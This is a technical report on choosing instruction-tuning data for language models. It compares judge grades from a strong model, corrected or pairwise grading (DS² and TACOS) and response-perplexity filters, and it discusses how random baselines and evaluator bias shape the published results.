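# Cheap filters for instruction-tuning data compared with judging by a language model

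## How instruction-tuning data are chosen and how a choice is tested

Instruction tuning trains a language model that only continues text to follow requests. The model has already been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on pairs of a request and an answer. The pairs usually come from a larger collection, called the pool, and since 2023 researchers have worked on deciding which pairs in a pool are worth keeping. A strong language model can grade every pair. Other methods use less computation by scoring each pair from its words or from a small model's predictions, but it is an open question how much worse their selections are, if they are worse at all.

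### A pair and its loss

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made 200 training pairs from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Each pair used an article's title, such as "How to cook an omelette?", as the request and the article's body as the answer.

During training the model reads the request and predicts the answer one token at a time, each time with the request and the correct earlier tokens in view. The loss measures how badly it predicts, and training pushes the loss down. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, write it for a single pair as an average over the answer's N tokens:

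$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(a_j \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Here q is the request and a_j is the j-th token of the answer. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so a few improbable tokens can make up most of a short answer's loss.

The request's tokens don't count toward the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: the model should learn to write answers, and a loss on the request would use part of the training signal for predicting users' questions. Some researchers doubt this convention. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found that including the request's tokens helped most when requests were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On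 the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on the request and the answer, and the conventional weighting never had the best average over their five benchmarks. They report that the best of 35 weightings gave an average gain of about 6.5 percent over the conventional one. They picked the best weighting on the same benchmarks, so a developer who had to fix the weights in advance should expect a smaller gain. The answer-only loss remains standard, and two of the cheap signals for choosing data reuse it.

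### Why developers cut a pool down

Language models wrote most of the answers in the best-known pools, so their mistakes go into training too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, found many incorrect or irrelevant answers in Alpaca, a widely used pool of 52,002 pairs, and noted that people checking such data by hand easily miss wrong answers that are eloquent. The other common complaint is repetition, which Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, still cite alongside low quality as the reason to select data. Near-duplicates take up training time and bias the model towards whatever the pool repeats.

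Chen and colleagues cut a training run from 80 minutes to 14 by keeping only 9,229 of Alpaca's pairs, but this saves very little money. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), the Stanford team that built the pool, put the price of training on all of it at under $100, after spending under $500 to generate the data. Filtering a pool of this size is therefore justified only if the trained model gives better answers. Savings start to matter with pools of a million pairs, where the price of running the filter also matters.

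The idea that a small set might be enough goes back largely to LIMA. Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 pairs. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new requests with those of other systems. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no clear difference, in 43 percent of cases against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs.

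Zhou and colleagues explain the result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. Some of their smaller experiments fit this. ChatGPT rated a 7-billion-parameter model's answers half a point more helpful on a six-point scale when the model was trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange pairs filtered for quality and style than when it was trained on 2,000 unfiltered pairs. Making a filtered set up to sixteen times larger brought no improvement. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also made better training data than wikiHow's uniform how-to titles, though the team concedes that the two sites may differ in other ways.

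LIMA does not show whether training on part of a pool can beat training on the whole pool. Its 1,000 pairs differ from Alpaca's 52,000 in authorship and style as well as in number, and any of these differences could explain its better answers. The method is also laborious, and Zhou and colleagues say it is hard to scale up. Later researchers therefore began choosing pairs automatically from existing pools.

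### The pools

Five pools recur in the experiments.

- Alpaca holds 52,002 pairs. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated both the requests and the answers, starting from 175 pairs written by people.
- Alpaca-GPT4 comes from Peng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*. It keeps Alpaca's requests and replaces the answers with GPT-4's.
- WizardLM also starts from Alpaca. ChatGPT rewrote the requests over four rounds into harder or rarer ones and answered them, which produced 250,000 pairs; *WizardLM* (2023) describes training on a sample of 70,000, the version that later experiments use.
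- OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of more than a million examples, which the developer Teknium assembled from 16 sources. They include mathematics, programming and conversation.
- WildChat contains a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected them by offering free access to people who agreed to share their transcripts.

The first three pools are closely related, so a filter that works on all of them has not passed three independent tests. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, raise a different objection, which is that such pools are small and come from a single source, while developers tune real systems on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples of mixed origin. They ran their own experiments on OpenHermes 2.5 and the English part of WildChat.

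### What the signals read

A signal is the number or label used to decide which pairs to keep. Two of the signals below need a scoring model, a language model that supplies token probabilities. The scoring model can be the target model, which will be trained on the chosen pairs, or a much smaller model.

| Signal | What it measures | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score | A strong language model's grade for the pair, for example 0 to 5 for accuracy | Request and answer together |
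| Response perplexity | How improbable the answer is under the scoring model's predictions | The answer, with the request as context |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | How much the request helps the scoring model to predict the answer | The answer twice, once with the request and once without |
| Tags | How many intentions or topics a request contains, and how many of the pool's tags a chosen set covers | The request |
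| Word overlap | How far two requests share the same words | The requests of two pairs |

These differences determine some of what each signal can catch. Tags and word overlap are computed without the answer, so they can't filter out a wrong answer to an interesting request. Perplexity and IFD use the answer but measure only how predictable it is, and a false statement can be as predictable as a true one. Of the five, only the judge is instructed to check whether the answer is right, and it may be mistaken. However, a judge that grades pairs one at a time will give two copies of a good pair the same high grade and keep both. Word overlap and tag coverage depend on what else is in the set, so they can exclude the second copy.

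The signals also differ in how much computation they need. A judge has to process every pair in the pool, while word overlap needs no model. Tags are a mixed case because ChatGPT wrote them in InsTag, the method that introduced them.

### The standard experiment

*A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the best selection method as the one that produces the subset with the highest score on a chosen evaluation. In practice this means training a model on the subset and looking at what it does, because nobody can tell from the pairs alone whether a selection was good. Most experiments follow the same steps.

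1. Compute the signal for every pair in the pool.
2. Keep the pairs it favours, up to a budget. Budgets of 5, 10 and 15 percent of the pool are common.
3. Train the target model on those pairs.
4. Train a comparison model from the same starting point, with the same settings, on different data.
5. Give both models the same test requests and compare their answers.

Researchers usually give another language model, the evaluator, a request with both models' answers, and it scores each answer. The scores tend to depend on the order of the answers, so researchers run every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both count a request as a win for a model if its answer scores higher in both orders, or higher in one and equal in the other. They count it as a tie if each model scores higher once, or if the scores are equal both times.

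The winning score condenses these results into one number. It is 1 plus the difference between wins and losses, divided by the number of comparisons. It runs from 0 to 2, and a value above 1 means that the first model did better. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li and colleagues asked three people to compare a model trained on 5 percent of Alpaca with one trained on all of it. Over 100 requests the majority vote gave the smaller set 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses:

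$$1 + \frac{49 - 26}{100} = 1.23$$

The winning score depends on losses as well as wins. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar vote on 5 percent of Alpaca-GPT4, again with 49 wins but with 5 ties and 46 losses, which gives 1.03. If the hundred requests are independent draws, the standard error is about 0.08 for the first score and 0.10 for the second. The first result is therefore a real lead on these requests, while the second is compatible with no difference. The score also doesn't show how the comparisons split among wins, ties and losses, since 60 wins and 40 losses give 1.2, and so do 20 wins and 80 ties.

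The choice of comparison model matters more than the formula. Many papers compare with a model trained on the full pool, which tests whether a developer can discard most of the data without harm. This is a weak test of the filter's signal, because discarding data at random also does little harm. *Superfiltering* included models trained on random samples of 5, 10 and 15 percent of Alpaca, which scored 0.936, 0.968 and 0.977 against the full-pool model, with GPT-4 as evaluator on a test set of 218 requests. The standard error on a set of that size is roughly 0.06. Discarding 95 percent of Alpaca at random therefore lowered the score by barely more than the standard error, so merely matching the full-pool model is almost no evidence that a filter's signal is useful.

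The test therefore needs a random baseline, which is a model trained on the same number of pairs drawn at random from the same pool. This baseline also controls for the amount of training. Chen and colleagues trained on their 9,229 pairs for as many passes as the original Alpaca run made over all 52,002, so their model received less than a fifth as many training examples in total. If such a model beats the full-pool model, shorter training might be part of the reason. The random-baseline model gets equally short training, so any difference between it and the filtered model comes from which pairs were chosen, apart from chance variation between runs.

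Researchers still leave out the random-choice baseline. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) reports that sets of 10,000 chosen pairs beat the full pool in 12 of 18 settings, but that result alone is little evidence of how well the pairs were chosen. Han and Huang's main table of winning scores includes the full pool and four rival selection methods, but not random choice. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), which covers selection for a particular task, finds that budgets vary widely between papers and that many papers omit the untuned model as a baseline.

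### Judge and evaluator

These experiments use language models at two points, and papers often call both the "judge". In this report, the judge grades training pairs before training, and its grades are one of the signals being tested. The evaluator compares the trained models' answers afterwards to measure the results. In *AlpaGasus*, ChatGPT was the judge and GPT-4 the evaluator.

Using one language model to select data and another to evaluate the result can bias the comparison. Both of those models come from OpenAI, and if they favor the same kind of answer, the judge will select it, the target model will learn it and the evaluator will score it highly, whether or not users would agree. Filters based on perplexity or word overlap don't share this advantage. Human votes are one check on the evaluator. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 78 to 79 percent of the time, about as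 often as the raters agreed with one another (78 to 82 percent). This suggests that GPT-4 is reasonably reliable on single comparisons, but the figures rest on 50 examples, and an evaluator can agree with people that often while its remaining errors all favor the same kind of answer. Many papers therefore add benchmarks with fixed correct answers, such as school mathematics or multiple-choice knowledge questions, whose scores don't depend on an evaluator's preferences.

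## ChatGPT grades the Alpaca data: the case for a judge

In 2023 Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade every pair in Alpaca and trained models on the highest-graded pairs. They compared these with models trained on the full pool or on random samples the same size as the selected set. This was the first full test of a judge as a filter for instruction-tuning data, and researchers still use the method as a baseline for new filters.

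### The prompt and the threshold

Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT each request, any accompanying input, and the answer. They asked it to rate one quality of the answer, for which they chose accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 5, with the score alone on the first line and an explanation below. After looking at the distribution of scores, they set the threshold at 4.5, which kept 9,229 of the 52,002 pairs, or 17.75 percent.

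They took the distribution as a sign that most of Alpaca is of low quality, but their figures support a milder reading. A threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 pairs, and ChatGPT scored in half-point steps, so roughly 30,000 pairs must have scored exactly 4.0. ChatGPT's explanations for the published examples with that score mention no errors. For example, ChatGPT described a comparison of commercial and investment banks as "mostly accurate" but lacking specific examples. Real failures scored lower, such as an empty answer to a request for a company logo, which received 2.0. If the examples are typical, most of the pairs that the filter removed were adequate answers that lost a point for missing detail, although the prompt had asked only about accuracy.

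### Results against the full pool and random choice

Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare their answers to 730 requests from four test sets. At both sizes, the models trained on the chosen pairs did better on all four sets than those trained on the full pool. They also did better than models trained on 9,000 random pairs, which is the stronger evidence that ChatGPT's grades are useful for choosing data.

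A looser filter, which kept the 39,000 pairs that scored at least 4.0, was less effective. The resulting model beat the full-pool model on two test sets and showed no advantage on the other two. Random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 of the 9,229 pairs chosen by the stricter filter gave worse models than the whole set, and about 6,000 pairs were needed to match the full pool.

In the human study, three people compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 requests, 40 from each test set. By majority vote, the filtered model had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses against the full-pool model. Its winning score was 1.19, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. The participants did not compare the filtered model with the random baseline, so the evidence that the judge's choices beat random ones comes from GPT-4's votes and four benchmarks with fixed answers.

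| Benchmark | 7B, random | 7B, chosen | 7B, full pool | 13B, random | 13B, chosen | 13B, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 | 38.60 | 38.92 | 38.67 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 | 33.40 | 34.40 | 33.84 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 | 44.98 | 46.12 | 47.89 |

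Models trained on the chosen pairs scored higher than those trained on random pairs in all eight comparisons, but several of the margins are tiny. On HumanEval, the chosen pairs led to only one more solved problem out of 164 at each model size. At 7 billion parameters, cutting the pool at random lowered the MMLU score by 3.9 points, and choosing pairs by grade recovered a little under half of that loss. A developer who cares mainly about the multiple-choice knowledge that MMLU tests would have done better to keep all 52,002 pairs.

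The method also worked with a different judge, a different grading criterion, and answers written by people. With Claude 2 as the judge, training on about 8,000 chosen pairs beat training on the full pool on three of the four test sets. When pairs were graded for helpfulness instead of accuracy, about 2,000 were enough to beat the full pool on three test sets. Filtering Dolly, a collection of 15,000 pairs written by people, left 2,996. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on these did better on all four benchmarks than one trained on the full collection or on a random 3,000 pairs.

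### The effect on coding examples

The 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat the full-pool model on 22 of the 29 skills in the WizardLM test set. Code generation was among the other seven. Chen and colleagues looked for the cause by counting the pairs that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#. The filter kept 85 of the 718 in Alpaca, removing 88.16 percent of them compared with 82.25 percent of the whole pool. At the overall rate, it would have kept about 127.

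They concluded that the filter had weakened the model's coding by removing too many of these examples. The benchmark table gives little support for this, since the filtered models scored slightly higher on HumanEval than the full-pool models. The imbalance is real, though, and the method could produce a larger one, because ChatGPT graded each pair without information about how many coding examples had already passed.

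### The argument for a judge

The main argument for a judge is that it reads the request and the answer together and can reject an answer that is fluent but false.

*OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that has trained models on more than 120 public datasets in over 600 runs, offers some support for grading the answer. Scores for the whole pair's correctness and completeness correlated positively with the trained models' results. Scores for the request alone mostly had weak or negative correlations, and the request's clarity correlated at −0.51 with results in mathematics. These correlations are across whole datasets, which also differ in origin and answer length, so they don't prove that grading individual pairs would improve a selection.

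Recent models are good at checking simple facts. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini's verdicts on answers to factual questions matched human labels in 99 percent of sampled cases. GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same verdict on 97.73 percent of the answers that all three labelled. These answers came from question-answering tests and are easier to check than the essays and plans that make up much of an instruction-tuning pool.

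A model's judgments are also limited by its knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that models recognise correct answers more reliably than incorrect ones. When a model first answered the question itself and used that answer as a reference, it became much better at spotting errors if its answer was right, but more likely to reject a correct answer if its own was wrong. A judge can therefore catch fluent but false answers, but mostly on subjects where it can usually answer correctly itself.

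### Where grades fail as a basis for selection

A judge can be right about most answers and still be a poor tool for choosing training data, partly because its scores are coarse. A developer who wanted 20,000 pairs from Alpaca would find only 9,229 with scores of 4.5 or more. The rest would have to come from the roughly 30,000 pairs tied at 4.0, which ChatGPT's grades could not rank, so more than half of the selection would be random.

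*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with three recent judges, each of which graded the same 15,406 answers to 4,000 requests in several formats. The effective number of levels in the table is 1 divided by the probability that two random answers receive the same score, so a scale with ten equally common values has ten effective levels.

| Format | Requests on which the top score was tied | Effective levels |
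|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 1.7–2.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 3.3–4.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 7.0–9.9 |

The 101-value scale was equivalent to one with fewer than ten values, because the judges put most of their scores on multiples of five. The number of ties depended almost entirely on the format, so using a stronger judge is unlikely to remove them.

Ties did less damage to the trained models than these figures suggest. Gondara and colleagues trained 45 models on selections made with one judge's scores, and 21 more on random choices, the longest answers or the whole pool. When they kept half of the requests (2,000 pairs), models trained on data selected by 1-to-5 scores won about 5 to 11 more comparisons per hundred than models trained on random choices, depending on the evaluator. With only 400 pairs, no format clearly beat random choice under more than two of the four evaluators.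 They found no reliable difference between formats however many pairs they kept, though their experiment could have missed a gap of a few points. Their judges chose among several answers to the same request, but Alpaca has only one answer per request, so a filter for Alpaca has to compare grades across unrelated tasks.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that models agree best with people on a scale of 0 to 5, the scale Chen and colleagues used. But a finer scale may be better for selecting data. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) finds that finer ratings often improve training even where they don't make the judgments more accurate. A finer scale can help simply by separating pairs that would tie on a coarse one.

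Grades are also inconsistent. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models graded each answer ten times with random sampling, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent score for that answer. Always taking the most probable output removes this variation, but it doesn't ensure that the model applies the same standard to every pair. The Dolly examples in Chen and colleagues' appendix include two short, correct definitions. ChatGPT gave the definition of Jenkins, a software tool, 5.0 and praised it as concise. It gave the definition of a bicameral legislature 4.0 because it lacked further information or examples. The filter's threshold was 4.5, so it kept the Jenkins definition and discarded the other.

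More capable models make fewer such errors, but they still make some. In *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025), GPT-4o and three professional annotators scored the quality of 200 answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's score equalled the annotators' rounded average in 147 cases, and the correlation was 0.79. That agreement is good enough to separate bad answers from good ones, but it gives less confidence in a filter like the one applied to Alpaca, where a half-point difference determined whether most pairs were kept. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models shift their standards between different answers to the same question, and that written rubrics substantially reduce the problem.

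A judge gives a pair the same grade whatever model the developer plans to train, and better grading would not change that. A model learns little from an answer it can already produce, even a flawless one. When *OpenDataArena* ranked its best datasets by their results on two generations of the Qwen model, the rankings correlated at 0.90 in mathematics but at −0.32 for general tasks. Comparing only the best datasets makes a low correlation more likely, but a fixed grade could not have predicted both rankings for general tasks.

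*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores for the educational value of code samples with estimates of how much each sample helped the trained model. The average estimated benefit tended to fall as the score rose from 1 to 4, though on one Java test it rose. The samples were pretraining data, so the result may not apply to pairs of requests and answers.

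In the other experiment, which used instruction data, Li, Yang and colleagues (*CROWDSELECT*, 2026) measured a request's difficulty by how poorly 19 models had answered it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the best available answers to the hardest requests and tested it on MT-Bench, where an evaluator scores answers from 1 to 10. The model scored 4.74, against 4.51 after training on the easiest requests and 4.41 after selection by a direct quality score. Their main table gives the same 4.41 for random selection, so either the quality score added nothing or one of the two figures is a mistake. The comparison between hard and easy requests doesn't depend on that figure, and it suggests that a request's difficulty matters in a way that a grade for the answer can miss.

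Finally, grading each pair separately ignores the mix of examples in the chosen set. As a result, the filter removed a disproportionate share of Alpaca's coding examples, and it can keep duplicates if they all pass the threshold. A developer can add a separate rule for diversity, as the next two methods do.

### DS²: correcting the grades

*Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats each grade as a noisy measurement of a true score. Its method, DS², estimates the noise without human grades. The paper applies DS² to 300,000 pairs from five collections, including Alpaca and WizardLM, with three models as judges.

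The method assumes that a pair and its two nearest neighbours have the same true score. The neighbours are the pairs with the most similar text, according to an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers. If neighbours receive different grades, the judge must have made at least one error. A simple case with two grades, pass and fail, shows how such disagreements reveal the error rates. Let p be the share of pairs that are truly good, a the probability that the judge passes a good pair, and b the probability that it passes a bad one. If its errors on neighbouring pairs are independent, then:

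$$P(\text{one pair passes}) = pa + (1-p)b$$

$$P(\text{a pair and one neighbour pass}) = pa^2 + (1-p)b^2$$

$$P(\text{a pair and both neighbours pass}) = pa^3 + (1-p)b^3$$

Counting grades in the pool gives estimates of the three probabilities on the left, which leaves three equations for p, a and b. With a perfect judge, a is 1 and b is 0, and all three probabilities equal p. When neighbours receive different grades, the probabilities fall from one line to the next, by amounts that depend on p, a and b. DS² uses six grades, so it estimates a six-by-six matrix of the probabilities that a pair with true score i receives grade j.

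DS² uses the matrix to estimate how many pairs at each grade are misgraded. It takes that many pairs, starting with those that agree least with their neighbours, and moves their grades towards the neighbours' grade. A further rule limits these changes, because otherwise many high grades would drop to 3, the most common grade. DS² then selects pairs from the highest grade downwards. Within a grade, it prefers unusual pairs, those far from their neighbours, instead of choosing at random.

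Pang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on sets of 10,000 pairs, each chosen in a different way, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. The average was 57.4 with randomly chosen pairs and 57.7 with the full 300,000.

| Judge | Highest grades only | With the preference for unusual pairs | With corrected grades as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
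| Mistral-7B | 58.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

Selecting by grades alone beat random choice by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. For every judge, preferring unusual pairs added more than correcting the grades did, so lack of diversity was a bigger problem in this pool than noise in the grades. The choice of judge made little difference, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, did about as well as GPT-4o-mini. The best selection beat random choice by four points, but more than half of that lead came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The same selection did worse than random choice on BBH.

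The correction could also undermine the main argument for a judge. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that texts about the same subject can be near neighbours even when one is right and the other wrong. Their examples of neighbours include percentage calculations that differ only in the numbers. If the judge gave one such calculation a low grade for a wrong answer, an error that only a judge can detect, that grade would differ from the neighbours' grades, and the correction might raise it.

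This risk matters less in their experiment because they didn't ask the judge about accuracy. They asked it to rate rarity, complexity and informativeness, and to give an overall rating. In one mistake they report, the judge gave a top grade to an answer that denied that Donald Trump had been shot in 2024, while a person gave the answer a 1. The judge may not have known about the shooting, but they also hadn't asked it to check facts.

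### TACOS: comparing pairs within a cluster

Giving the judge something to compare with also makes grades more consistent. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on picking the better of two answers to the same request. Scoring each answer separately achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice, while comparing the two directly achieved 61 percent.

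*TACOS* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to training data, where most requests have only one answer. GPT-4o first tags every pair with its topics and intentions, and the method groups pairs with similar tags into clusters. GPT-4 then scores two pairs from the same cluster together, giving each a score from 1 to 100. It scores them again in the opposite order, and the method keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

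The effect of this swap depends on the judge. Gondara and colleagues had their judges compare thousands of answers with exact copies. Two judges called at least 95 percent of these comparisons ties. The third, Nemotron, did so in only 42 percent and otherwise tended to favour the answer shown first.

He and colleagues selected 1,000 Alpaca pairs and trained LLaMA-2-7B on them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an evaluator compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the trained model won 6.21 percent of the time. Training on the full pool gave 2.74 percent, and training on the 1,000 pairs with the highest individual grades from GPT-3.5 gave 2.69 percent. The advantage depends on the test and the target model. With Mistral-7B, the pairs chosen by individual grades gave a slightly higher score on MT-Bench, 6.06 to 6.00.

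Much of the gain may not come from comparison. The individual grades came from GPT-3.5, a weaker judge than GPT-4, and the TACOS model's answers were about twice as long as those of the model it beat. Evaluators tend to favour long answers. The experiments also lack a random baseline. He and colleagues ran a better test, comparing the full method with versions that lack one part, on 2,060 test comparisons each. The full method had a winning score of 1.39 against a version that graded pairs individually and 1.35 against one without tags, so comparison and tags both seem to help.

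Changing the scale made the largest difference. The full method's winning score was 1.67 against an otherwise identical version that scored pairs from 1 to 10. It is odd that a coarser scale did more harm than removing the comparisons, especially as Gondara and colleagues found no reliable difference between scales after training. Only 1,000 of the 52,002 pairs could be selected, so ties at the top of a ten-point scale could leave much of the choice to chance, but He and colleagues don't report how many ties there were.

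## Response perplexity: experiments that disagree on which end to keep

A judge processes each pair and then writes a grade for it. Response perplexity takes less computation, because the scoring model processes the pair once and writes nothing. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues define it as the exponential of L, the answer's average loss per token given the request:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(a \mid q) = e^{L}$$

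Perplexity rises whenever the loss rises, so ranking the pairs by either gives the same order. This loss is also called cross-entropy, as in the later experiments on a million examples. Researchers disagree about which part of the ranking makes the best training data. Some have kept the most surprising answers, some the least surprising, and some those in the middle.

### What one number mixes together

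Suppose the request is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer is "The capital is Canberra", with each word a single token. A small scoring model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. Their losses are 0.69, 0.22, 0.69 and 3.00, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is about 3.16. This is roughly the perplexity the model would have if it spread its probability evenly over three tokens at each step.

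Small models often confuse a country's capital with its largest city, so this one might find "Sydney" more probable than "Canberra". Changing only the last word gives these results:

| Last word | Its probability | Perplexity of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney (false) | 0.3 | 2.02 |
| Canberra (true) | 0.05 | 3.16 |
| Toronto (false) | 0.001 | 8.41 |

The true answer has a higher perplexity than the common mistake and a lower one than the absurd answer, so a filter that keeps only the lowest or only the highest perplexities would favour a false answer.

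High perplexity can come from a mistake, a difficult task or an unusual style, and perplexity alone isn't enough to tell which. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li and colleagues print the losses of several Alpaca answers. A poem about a struggle against an unseen force has a loss of 3.34, or a perplexity of 28, while a short description of the coronavirus has a perplexity of 2. Verse leaves far more choices open at each word, so the higher perplexity doesn't make the poem a worse answer. The opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, given in reply to a request for a famous quotation, has a perplexity of only 1.03, presumably because the model had memorised it.

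### The effect of length

A response can also have high perplexity because it is short. Average loss tends to fall as an answer grows longer, because later tokens have more context. The first tokens are hard to predict because the request alone often doesn't determine whether the answer will open with a heading, a full sentence or a single word. After a few sentences, the preceding text has established the subject, the format and much of the vocabulary.

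A simple case shows the size of the effect. If each of the first five tokens has a loss of 3 and every later token has a loss of 1, the average over N tokens is:

$$L = \frac{5 \times 3 + (N-5) \times 1}{N} = 1 + \frac{10}{N}$$

An answer of 10 tokens then has a perplexity of 7.4, one of 100 tokens has 3.0, and one of 500 has 2.8. A developer who kept the answers with the highest perplexity would collect short ones, even if they were no harder than the long ones.

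Very short answers can have very high or very low perplexity, since a single token may decide the score. One Alpaca request asks for the emotion in an angry tweet, and the answer is "Frustration". This answer has a loss of 6.59 without the request, which Li and colleagues attribute to its shortness. Adding the request lowers the loss to 0.60, because the tweet contains the word "frustrated".

The relation between length and perplexity can reverse when a pool mixes sources. In *Instruction Mining*, Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023) built 129 training sets by mixing Alpaca with answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and the volunteer-written Open Assistant collection. Mean perplexity was 2.62 in a set whose answers averaged 199 tokens and 4.45 in another whose answers averaged 478. Perplexity was probably higher in sets with longer answers because they contained more human writing, which is harder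 for a language model to predict than Alpaca's machine-written text.

### Keeping the most surprising answers

The argument for keeping high-perplexity responses is that surprising answers produce larger losses, and therefore larger updates during training, while the model learns little from answers it can already produce.

In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues tested perplexity as an alternative to their own signal. They scored Alpaca with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and trained LLaMA2-7B on the chosen pairs. They don't say which end of the ranking they kept, but they introduce perplexity as a measure of difficulty and look for difficult examples throughout, so they almost certainly kept the high end. GPT-4 then compared each resulting model with one trained on the full dataset.

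| Share of Alpaca kept | Winning score, perplexity | Winning score, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.261 | 0.936 |
| 10% | 0.569 | 0.968 |
| 15% | 0.610 | 0.977 |

On a test set of 218 requests, a score of 0.261 means that the model lost 161 more comparisons than it won, so it won at most 28. The filter must have been selecting pairs that make bad training data, because a useless signal would have done about as well as random choice and this one did far worse. The gap to random choice was widest at the smallest budget, which suggests that the worst pairs have the very highest perplexities.

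GPT-2's weakness could be part of the explanation, but a similar experiment with a larger scoring model also went badly. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li and colleagues briefly trained LLaMA-7B on about 1,000 pairs, used it to score Alpaca, and then trained the original LLaMA-7B on the 5 percent of pairs with the highest loss. The resulting model scored 10 points lower on TruthfulQA than one trained on a random 5 percent (26.67 against 36.67) and about 4 points lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but 2.5 points higher on MMLU. Three people also compared both models with one trained on pairs chosen by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), a score that corrects for how predictable the answer is without the instruction. The IFD model won 76 of 100 comparisons with the high-loss model and lost 9. Against the random-choice model, it won 58 and lost 19.

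Li and colleagues argue that a high loss may reflect the answer's text more than the difficulty of following the request. They say loss was a reasonable measure of difficulty when models had to learn both facts and instruction-following during tuning. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, models now learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and an answer can be improbable for reasons largely unrelated to what tuning should teach. The length effect probably made loss even less reliable on Alpaca, which contains many requests to classify or edit a sentence, and these have short answers.

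### Keeping the least surprising answers

Cao and colleagues' results suggest keeping low-perplexity responses, though the evidence is less clear than it first appears. They wanted to predict the quality of a training set without training on it. They tuned LLaMA-2-7B on each of 129 sets of 1,000 pairs and measured the tuned model's loss on GPT-4's answers to 80 other requests, treating a lower loss as evidence of better training data. They then looked for properties of the sets that predicted this loss.

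Considered on its own, higher perplexity went with higher loss. Cao and colleagues suggest that high-perplexity text was rare in pretraining and may fall outside ordinary language. But longer answers also went with higher loss, and the sets with longer answers tended to have higher perplexities, so the correlation can't separate the effect of perplexity from that of length. It also can't separate either effect from that of the answers' source. The loss was also measured on GPT-4's answers, so a training set can lower it simply by resembling GPT-4's style.

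Perplexity doesn't appear in the final formula, which they chose from regressions on nine properties:

$$\log L \approx 0.0274 - 0.0078R + 0.4421U - 0.3212N - 0.1520C$$

Here R is the score from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. U, N and C are automatic scores for understandability, naturalness and coherence. The formula explains 52 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the loss. Perplexity may overlap with these measures, but the regression is no evidence that it adds anything to them.

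The formula's results are mixed. Cao and colleagues used it to choose 1,000 pairs from 100,000 in OpenOrca, a collection of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model trained on the chosen pairs had a loss of 0.711 on GPT-4's answers to MT-Bench, compared with 0.746 for a model trained on random pairs. But with 10,000 pairs, the model trained on chosen pairs averaged 58.65 over four standard benchmarks, and the one trained on random pairs averaged 58.74.

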